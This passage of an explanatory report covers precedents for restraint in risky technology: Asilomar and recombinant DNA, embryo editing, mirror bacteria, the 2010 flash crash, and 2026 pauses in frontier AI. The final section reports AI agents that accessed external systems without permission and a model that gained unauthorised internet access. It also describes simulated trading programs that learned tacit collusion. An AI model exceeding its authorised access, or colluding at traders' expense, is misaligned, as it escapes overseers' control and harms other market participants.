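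Only survivors can examine the record, which may make the risk of nuclear war look lower than it was. If 1,000 worlds each had a 5 per cent yearly risk from 1945, about 16 would reach 2026 without a nuclear war. If any such war killed everybody, every living historian would be in one of those 16 worlds and would see 81 years without nuclear war, just as she would if the risk were tiny. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) call this effect the *Anthropic Shadow*. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that it biases estimates of risk. One reason to doubt the bias is that a historian is more likely to be alive if the risk was low, so her survival is some evidence of safety. The effect is also weaker for nuclear war than for human extinction, because even a very large war would probably leave some historians alive.

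Even an exact figure for the yearly risk would not settle the dispute, because a risk of 0.1 per cent could result from excellent safeguards, strong deterrence, or leaders who had no wish to fight. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know how often warning systems fail and how close each failure came to a launch. Hart and Goldwater's report gives part of the failure rate. It lists 147 false alarms in the 18 months to June 1980 that were serious enough for officers to evaluate a possible attack. Nobody knows the chance that one of them would have led to war, and most comparable Russian and Chinese records are still secret.

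## Genetic engineering, restrained before harm appeared

In 1974, a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain genetic experiments that had not hurt anybody, whereas the main limits on nuclear weapons came after Hiroshima. The biologists were calling for a voluntary moratorium, an agreement among researchers to put off some line of work. Scientists have since tried the same approach with editing the genes of human embryos and building bacteria from mirror-image molecules.

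The 1974 request concerned recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. They use an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and mix it with DNA from another species cut the same way. Some of the loops close with a piece of foreign DNA inside. When researchers put such a loop into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. It may also make the protein the DNA encodes, such as human insulin.

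### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A student in his laboratory was interested in growing the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called Berg to object. Some scientists feared that bacteria carrying the DNA could escape and give people cancer. Berg wrote in 2008 that he had deferred the experiments until he could be sure there was no risk.

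By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a much easier way to splice DNA. Scientists who heard about it at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee. The following July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) called on scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the danger or found a way to contain it. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The 11 signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Boyer and Cohen signed, though they had more to lose from a delay than almost anyone. Everyone observed the pause, according to the National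 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a quarrelsome meeting. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without the strict rules that one working group proposed. On the third evening, lawyers explained who might have to pay if an experiment made somebody ill, and one suggested that the secretary of labor could end up writing the rules. The organisers then worked through the night on a statement of their own. The meeting approved it the next morning, with four or five people voting against it.

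The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), allowed most research to go ahead, provided that containment matched the estimated risk. Protection was to be strict at first, then change as evidence came in. A few experiments still had to wait, including those that copied toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

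### Containment and enforcement

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) and the National Library of Medicine explain the levels as follows.

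| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for some procedures, and care not to create airborne droplets |
| P3 | Air that flows into the whole laboratory, so that germs do not drift out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks, and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the gut |
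| EK2 | K-12 altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million survives outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers have checked by feeding it to animals |

Biological containment was the more original idea, and the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted it energetically at Asilomar. Researchers could, for example, make the bacteria depend on a nutrient scarce in nature, or make them sensitive to sunlight and bile. The two kinds of containment were partly interchangeable. Copying random pieces of monkey DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, so using a safer bacterium could save the expense of a P4 laboratory.

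The guidelines were not law, but NIH could enforce them on the researchers it funded, and other federal agencies soon imposed them on theirs (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, several of which would have covered private companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, though New York State, Maryland and a handful of towns made them compulsory.

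Scientists had several reasons to comply. NIH paid for most of the research and could cut off a grant, and biologists were used to its committees judging their work. The lawyers' warnings and the bills in Congress made rules written by scientists look like the best available. It probably also helped that the rules let most work continue, so a researcher who obeyed lost some time and money but could still make a career in the field.

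Compliance was not perfect. Early in 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team took the rule seriously enough to destroy the copies and repeat the work with an approved plasmid, but the breach became public only months later. NIH relied heavily on laboratories to report their own violations.

### The cost of caution

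The feared harm did not appear. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that the bacterial strain K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it dangerous. NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. In 1981 it exempted most experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used. Two years later, Talbot reported that researchers had made millions of recombinant bacteria and other clones in thousands of laboratories without anyone demonstrating a hazard.

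The absence of accidents is weak evidence that the rules worked, because there were still no accidents after NIH dropped most of them. Ordinary experiments with K-12 were probably safe all along, so containing them prevented little. The record provides much less evidence about experiments that stayed under tight control, such as those with genes for powerful toxins, because few people did them.

The rules mainly burdened researchers, some of whom had to compete for space in the few high-containment laboratories. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its attempt to copy the human insulin gene to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research centre, but returned with rat DNA by mistake. Genentech, a new company that Boyer had co-founded, was the first to produce human insulin in bacteria. It had built the gene from chemicals, and the guidelines restricted synthetic DNA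 much less than DNA from human cells. The insulin reached patients in 1982, so the rules cannot have delayed that drug for long.

The 1974 pause itself looks like a reasonable price for information. It lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, and at the time nobody had good data on whether K-12 could survive in people or pass on its genes. The delay in relaxing the rules is harder to defend, since it took NIH 18 months to act on what the experts had agreed at the 1977 workshop. Much of that time went on public hearings and comments, however, and these probably helped to calm the public alarm that had produced the bills in Congress. When an interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he replied that it had been the right thing to do at the time, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*

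### What Asilomar left out

Berg chose who was invited to Asilomar, and no public interest groups took part. During the meeting, Science for the People, a group whose members included molecular biologists, circulated a letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the practice of scientists regulating themselves, which people have celebrated as a model ever since.

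Later events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that the organisers had little reason to fear outsiders. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied the matter. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the residents understood the question and largely agreed with the scientists, recommending that the research be allowed under the NIH rules with a few additions.

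The meeting also kept to laboratory safety. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, wrote that it dealt with "the means, not the ends", and left out human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research. Berg later replied that the organisers had to make an urgent safety decision in a few days and expected to take up other questions as they became pressing. That is a fair defence of the agenda, and a broader agenda might well have prevented any agreement. It does less to justify the lack of any comparable meeting on those other questions in the next few years.

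Weapons were the most serious omission. Many participants worried about them, but the organisers excluded the subject, saying the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). NIH's advisory committee gave the same reason in June 1982, when it declined to add a ban on weapons work to the guidelines. The Soviet Union had signed the convention but was secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. A debate at Asilomar would probably not have stopped that programme, but it could have drawn attention to how little the convention did to detect cheating. The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 put biological weapons on the agenda and invited more than 300 people from a much wider range of backgrounds (Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning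 Returns*).

### Heritable editing of human embryos

CRISPR, a technique introduced in 2012, uses a short strand of RNA to guide an enzyme that cuts DNA at a chosen place. If scientists edit an early embryo, the change can end up in every cell, including eggs or sperm, and pass to later generations. The technique may also cut in the wrong place or alter only some of the cells, and nobody can test for every effect before the child is born.

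In March 2015, Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, published *A Prudent Path Forward for Genomic Engineering and Germline Gene Modification* with 16 colleagues. The paper strongly discouraged, for the time being, any attempt to produce children from edited embryos. That December an international summit in Washington called such attempts irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. But a 2017 report by the US national academies concluded that clinical trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases, under strict conditions.

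He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, cited that report when he applied to a hospital ethics committee. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers in his trial had HIV, but clinics could already prevent them from passing it on by washing their sperm. His data showed that one twin still had an unaltered copy of the gene, and that the edits did not match the natural mutation known to protect people. A third edited child was born in 2019.

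That December, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime in 2021. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, had already found bans on the practice in 75 of the 96 countries whose policies they examined.

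In the United States, the ban is a clause that Congress has added to the annual budget since late 2015. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. It does not stop private companies from editing embryos in the laboratory, and several have begun preparing for a change in the law. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that another company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders.

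One of those founders, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. Its scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test which editing tools correct a disease mutation safely, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Tie argues that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases that editing could prevent in the next generation. This overstates the need for editing, because most couples at risk can already test several embryos and choose an unaffected one. Editing would mainly help the few who cannot produce an unaffected embryo, unless parents also wanted it for traits such as height or intelligence.

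In May 2025, three gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium. Restraint has held fairly well in clinics since 2018, but it now depends more on the law and less on agreement among researchers.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one form, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would be a living cell made entirely of these reversed molecules.

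In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues argued in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* with a 299-page technical report, that nobody should. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The immune system recognises germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and it has to cut up their proteins to mount a full response. It would do both poorly with mirror proteins.
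2. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would mostly be unable to infect or digest mirror bacteria.
3. Mirror bacteria could not use much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat, but some nutrients have no handedness, and these might be enough for them to grow.
4. They could therefore spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody would have a way to recall them.

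The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They did not object to research on mirror molecules in general. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had hoped to build mirror organisms before their own analysis persuaded them not to. Adamala herself had worked towards a mirror cell.

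Each step in this argument is inferred from ordinary biology, since there is no mirror organism to study. British government advisers have noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect normal cells, according to the Russian-language news site KZ24. But this uncertainty is a poor reason to build a mirror bacterium. The pause of 1974 gave researchers time to test weakened bacteria safely, whereas a decisive test of mirror bacteria would require making the organisms the scientists fear.

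John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that almost everyone considers mirror life "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Specialists disagree more about where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

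Most of the official response so far is non-binding advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium in 2025, and scientific advisers to the UN secretary-general issued a warning in 2026. In July 2026 the research institute RAND published a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life. It advises the United States to work with China and avoid secrecy, because rivals might otherwise suspect each other and start a race (Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*). Other proposals include screening orders for unusual DNA and RNA.

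Policymakers probably still have time to turn this advice into rules. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in ten to 30 years.

### How many people have to comply

Early restraint was easiest when few people could do the work, a shared funder paid for it, and nobody urgently wanted the product. In 1974, most of the leading researchers on recombinant DNA could fit into one conference hall, and hardly any of them had a company. By the 1980s many did, and according to the South Seattle Emerald article, it is doubtful that anyone could repeat Asilomar with so much money at stake. He Jiankui raised his own funds, according to Chinese investigators, so he did not need a research council's approval. CRISPR is also cheap, and fertility clinics are widespread.

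A moratorium is much less likely to hold when many people could break it. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With ten laboratories, the chance that all of them comply for a year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. With 200 laboratories, it is about 13 per cent.

The harm a single breach can do depends on the technology. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and perhaps their descendants, but the Chinese authorities could punish him and deter others. A single escape of mirror bacteria might be impossible to contain. A moratorium that nearly everyone obeyed could therefore work for embryo editing but fail completely for mirror life. For now, building a mirror cell would take scientific breakthroughs and a large investment, so very few laboratories could do it. Demand for a mirror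 cell is also weak, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without one. Society would therefore lose little by forgoing mirror bacteria, even if they turned out to be harmless.

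## Automated share trading and the crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered most of the loss in little more than half an hour. At the worst moment the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 9 per cent on the day. The "flash crash" happened much too quickly for anyone to deliberate, whereas the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 had seven months to talk. Much of the damage still proved reversible, because most prices recovered on their own and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

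### How automated trading works

A modern exchange is a computer that keeps a list, called the order book, of offers to buy and sell. A limit order names a price and can wait in the book until somebody accepts it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. When few buy orders are waiting, a large market order to sell uses up the highest-priced ones and then trades with those that remain, however low their prices.

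Investors rarely enter large orders by hand. A fund selling a big holding uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits the sale into thousands of small orders. High-frequency traders run programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they try to end the day with almost no holdings. Other programs look for an asset trading at different prices in two markets, then buy it in the cheaper market and sell it in the other. These programs can spread a fall in price from one market to the next almost instantly.

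The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. E-minis trade only on the electronic system of CME Group, a Chicago exchange operator, while a company's shares trade on many competing exchanges.

### From 2.32 to 3.08 p.m.

The table follows *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. The times for Accenture, a consulting company, come from CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). All times are New York time.

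| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.32 | With markets already nervous about Greek debt, a fund company's algorithm starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | The E-mini falls by about 3 per cent, and high-frequency traders who had been buying begin to sell |
| 2.45.13 to 2.45.27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls by another 1.7 per cent |
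| 2.45.28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1 per cent of the morning's level, and CME's system pauses trading |
| 2.45.33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2.46.10 | The New York Stock Exchange slows trading in Accenture |
| 2.47.54 | Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, changes hands elsewhere for one cent |
| 3.08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

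The fund company had set its algorithm to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This was a poor rule for a panic, because volume rises when traders hurriedly pass the same contracts back and forth. According to CME, volume rose from about 74,000 contracts in the five minutes after 2.30 to 276,000 in the five minutes after 2.45. At 9 per cent, the algorithm's sales would have risen from about 1,300 contracts a minute to about 5,000. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the company had taken more than five hours.

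CME's system paused trading automatically, as it was programmed to do when stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent. Many investors leave stop orders, which sell if the price drops to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or withdraw orders but not complete trades.

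The price stopped falling and began to rise at exactly the moment of the pause. A single event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the fund company still had about 40,000 contracts to sell and sold them while the price rose, so the recovery did not depend on the company ceasing to sell.

Shares had no equivalent. The New York Stock Exchange could slow its own trading in Accenture, but orders then went to other exchanges, where hardly anyone was buying. Some could be filled only at "stub quotes", token offers such as one cent that dealers posted because they had to quote a price, and that they never expected anyone to accept.

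### Whether high-frequency traders caused the fall

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. They had confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each of the more than 15,000 accounts. Using only the first three days, they picked out accounts that bought and sold all day while keeping their holdings small. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, as market makers. They then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with the price.

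Market makers generally bought as the price fell, which slows a fall. High-frequency traders did the reverse, buying in the same seconds that the price rose and selling in the same seconds that it fell. Market makers changed their pattern during the crash, but high-frequency traders traded much as they had on the three ordinary days.

They also could absorb very little of the selling. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, while in the minutes before the low, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Shortly before the pause, as prices dropped sharply, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

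The versions of the paper differ on how much high-frequency traders were to blame. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded in their 2011 draft that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the traders "contributed" by rushing to trade ahead of everyone else. The published version makes no causal claim, because prices and holdings affect each other and the data cannot separate the two. The traders do seem to have amplified the fall. Their normal behaviour is not much of a defence, since selling into a falling price does far more harm when nobody else is buying.

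The regulators' emphasis on the fund company drew more criticism. Euromoney's *Securities trading* found that not everyone in the business was convinced. The company's sales made up only around 7 per cent of E-mini trading in the quarter of an hour before the low, and it sold more than half of its contracts after the low. But its share of volume is misleading, because so much of the volume was short-term traders dealing with one another. The company was only selling, and 35,000 contracts was far more than the short-term traders were willing to hold.

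The data firm Nanex argued that the algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it could not have driven the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the company's trades and found that about half of its sell orders were market orders. They put more weight on a breakdown in the usual trading between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index, which left the futures market short of buyers.

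CME saw no sign that high-frequency traders were responsible and suspected the share exchanges' conflicting rules. It had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though what happened to Accenture supports it.

The joint report also did not identify a possible contributor. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, to make other traders expect a fall. He pleaded guilty the next year. His program ran for hours that day but stopped a few minutes before the steepest drop, so he may have helped to reduce the number of buyers without triggering the collapse. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had written in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and the later evidence mostly supports that view.

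### The cancelled trades

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2.40 and 3.00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from the price at 2.40. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, many of them for small investors. CME cancelled no futures trades.

The exchanges chose the 60 per cent threshold after the crash, and it left many losses in place. If a share stood at $40 at 2.40 p.m., they cancelled a sale at $16 but let a sale at $17 stand, leaving the seller with a $23 loss. Investors who had left stop orders, often as a precaution, did especially badly. In September, Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, estimated that more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop orders were triggered between 2.30 and 3 p.m. She calculated that if those investors had sold at an average of 10 per cent below the closing price, they would have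 lost over $200 million.

Cancelling trades can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a trader had bought the same share for $15 and resold it for $30, her purchase would have been cancelled but her sale would have stood. She would then have owed a share she no longer had, and would have needed to buy one for about $40. The joint report warned that traders who fear this may stop buying during a fall, when buyers are most needed.

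### Automatic limits since 2010

In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which are rules that stop trading automatically after a large price move. At first they imposed a five-minute pause on any S&P 500 share that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The SEC later banned stub quotes and replaced the improvised 60 per cent threshold for cancelling trades with fixed thresholds. In an event affecting more than 20 shares, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30 per cent from a reference price.

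A system called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced the early circuit breakers in 2013. It prevents trades outside a moving band, usually 5 per cent either side of the recent average price for large companies. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses that share for five minutes, so an order can no longer go to another exchange during a pause, as the Accenture orders did.

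Regulators also tightened the market-wide circuit breakers. The old ones required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, so they were not triggered on 6 May. The new ones stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends the day's trading.

These rules have worked unevenly. On 24 August 2015, after Asian markets fell overnight, Limit Up-Limit Down halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. The prices of many funds had fallen far below the value of the shares they held, and traders could not work out what a fund was worth while trading in some of those shares was halted. The exchanges then changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

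The market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Prices kept falling after some of the halts, but investors had good reasons to sell, and no shares traded for a cent, as some had in 2010. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and brokers concluded that the halts had worked as intended. Its members had helped to write the rules it was judging, but it also found little sign that traders had rushed to sell before a halt.

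Traders in China appeared to rush to sell in January 2016, when new circuit breakers there paused trading after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market after 7 per cent. On their fourth day in use, the breakers shut the market within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended them that night. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to explain why this can happen. Investors who expect a halt want to sell before they are trapped, which makes prices more volatile as the threshold gets closer. China's two thresholds were so close together that reaching the first was likely to set off a rush towards the second.

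### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a software installation mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. A technician copied new code to seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new system reused the signal that switched the old program on. Years earlier, Knight had also moved the function that notified the old program when an order was complete.

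When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. It made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, in response to 212 customer orders. By the time Knight stopped it, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight could stop trading without anyone else's agreement. But its software did not cut off trading when its losses or holdings grew too large, so staff had to find the fault while the software was still trading. An internal system had sent them 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the emergency, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old program on those as well.

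The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the six, Wizzard Software, had risen from $3.50 to $14.76. In most of the other shares, Knight's orders had moved prices by much less than 30 per cent, so the trades stood under the rules written after the flash crash. Schapiro said those rules had given the market certainty and that the new circuit breakers had limited the disruption, according to CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012).

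This was harsh on Knight but probably right, since the traders on the other side had done nothing wrong and the firm could have prevented the error. The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, and it later paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Outside investors rescued the firm within days in return for a majority stake, and it merged with a rival the next year.

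### Why correction was possible

In both episodes, machines did most of the damage before anyone understood it. The flash crash was easier to stop because CME had planned its response and had sole control of E-mini trading. It was also easier to correct, because the exchanges could cancel trades made at absurd prices without knowing what had caused those prices. The regulators' full report came out almost five months after the exchanges cancelled the trades.

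Cancelling trades also depended on a complete record of them and a delay before settlement. In 2010, buyers and sellers of American shares exchanged money and shares three working days after a trade, so the exchanges could cancel trades before anything had changed hands. American shares now settle after one working day, which leaves less time. There is no comparable way to undo a child's exposure to lead in the air.

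Cryptocurrency markets have no common mechanism for halting trading, so each exchange can halt only its own. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. Within a day, exchanges had automatically closed more than $19 billion of bets that customers had made with borrowed money, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Binance, the largest exchange, later paid some customers about $283 million in compensation, but no authority could cancel trades across the market.

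### Trading by AI systems

An exchange can still halt trading in the shares it lists when AI programs are trading them, and the programs' trades leave the same records as anyone else's. But AI traders could cause trouble that existing rules miss. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which trading programs learned by trial and error. Without communicating, the programs learned to compete less with one another and made larger profits at other traders' expense. This can happen without a sudden price change, so it would not trip a circuit breaker, and investigators would find no messages between the programs to prove a conspiracy. However, the simulated market was very simple, and nobody has shown that trading programs behave this way on real exchanges.

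The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that many firms could rely on similar AI models and so sell at the same moment. It also said that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. A circuit breaker would still stop trading, but buyers might not return during the pause if their models all gave the same advice.

Some experimental evidence is more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a Federal Reserve paper, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models repeat a laboratory experiment on herding, the tendency to copy other traders. The models relied more on their own information than the human participants had, and herded less. But the experiment gave each trader separate private information. If firms used the same model and the same data, their programs could all sell at the same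 time without copying one another.

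## Attempts to slow frontier AI development in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), each paused parts of their work for safety reasons. One pause at OpenAI lasted 11 days, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. No automatic rule like the stock market's circuit breakers can halt frontier AI developers.

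When a company delays a model's release, its staff can still use the model, including to help build the next one. Pausing training stops a company from improving its models for a time, but its rivals can carry on, so slowing the whole field would require most of the leading developers to hold back together. A pause is also much harder to check than a delayed release, because only someone with access to the company's computers can tell whether it is training a model.

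### From Anthropic's dropped pledge to the White House accord

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as the company's models become more capable. A new version of the policy took effect without it on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

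In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development.

The same month, OpenAI discovered that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had accessed external computer systems without permission. Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents. In August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic announced in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also suspended some of its riskier training.

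By September, senior people at both companies were asking for more. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the July incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents behaving the same way could cause catastrophic damage.

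Amodei thought that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He was not proposing a halt. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

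1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the second step needs government help because competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law, so Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

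OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators as well. xAI's Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). President Trump refused to slow AI down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

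OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. Eight days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, which probably made it easier for Trump to sign.

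### What stopped, and for how long

The companies themselves made every decision in the table. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's August dates come from its own account, *Path to Astra*.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | What ended it |
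|---|---|---|---|
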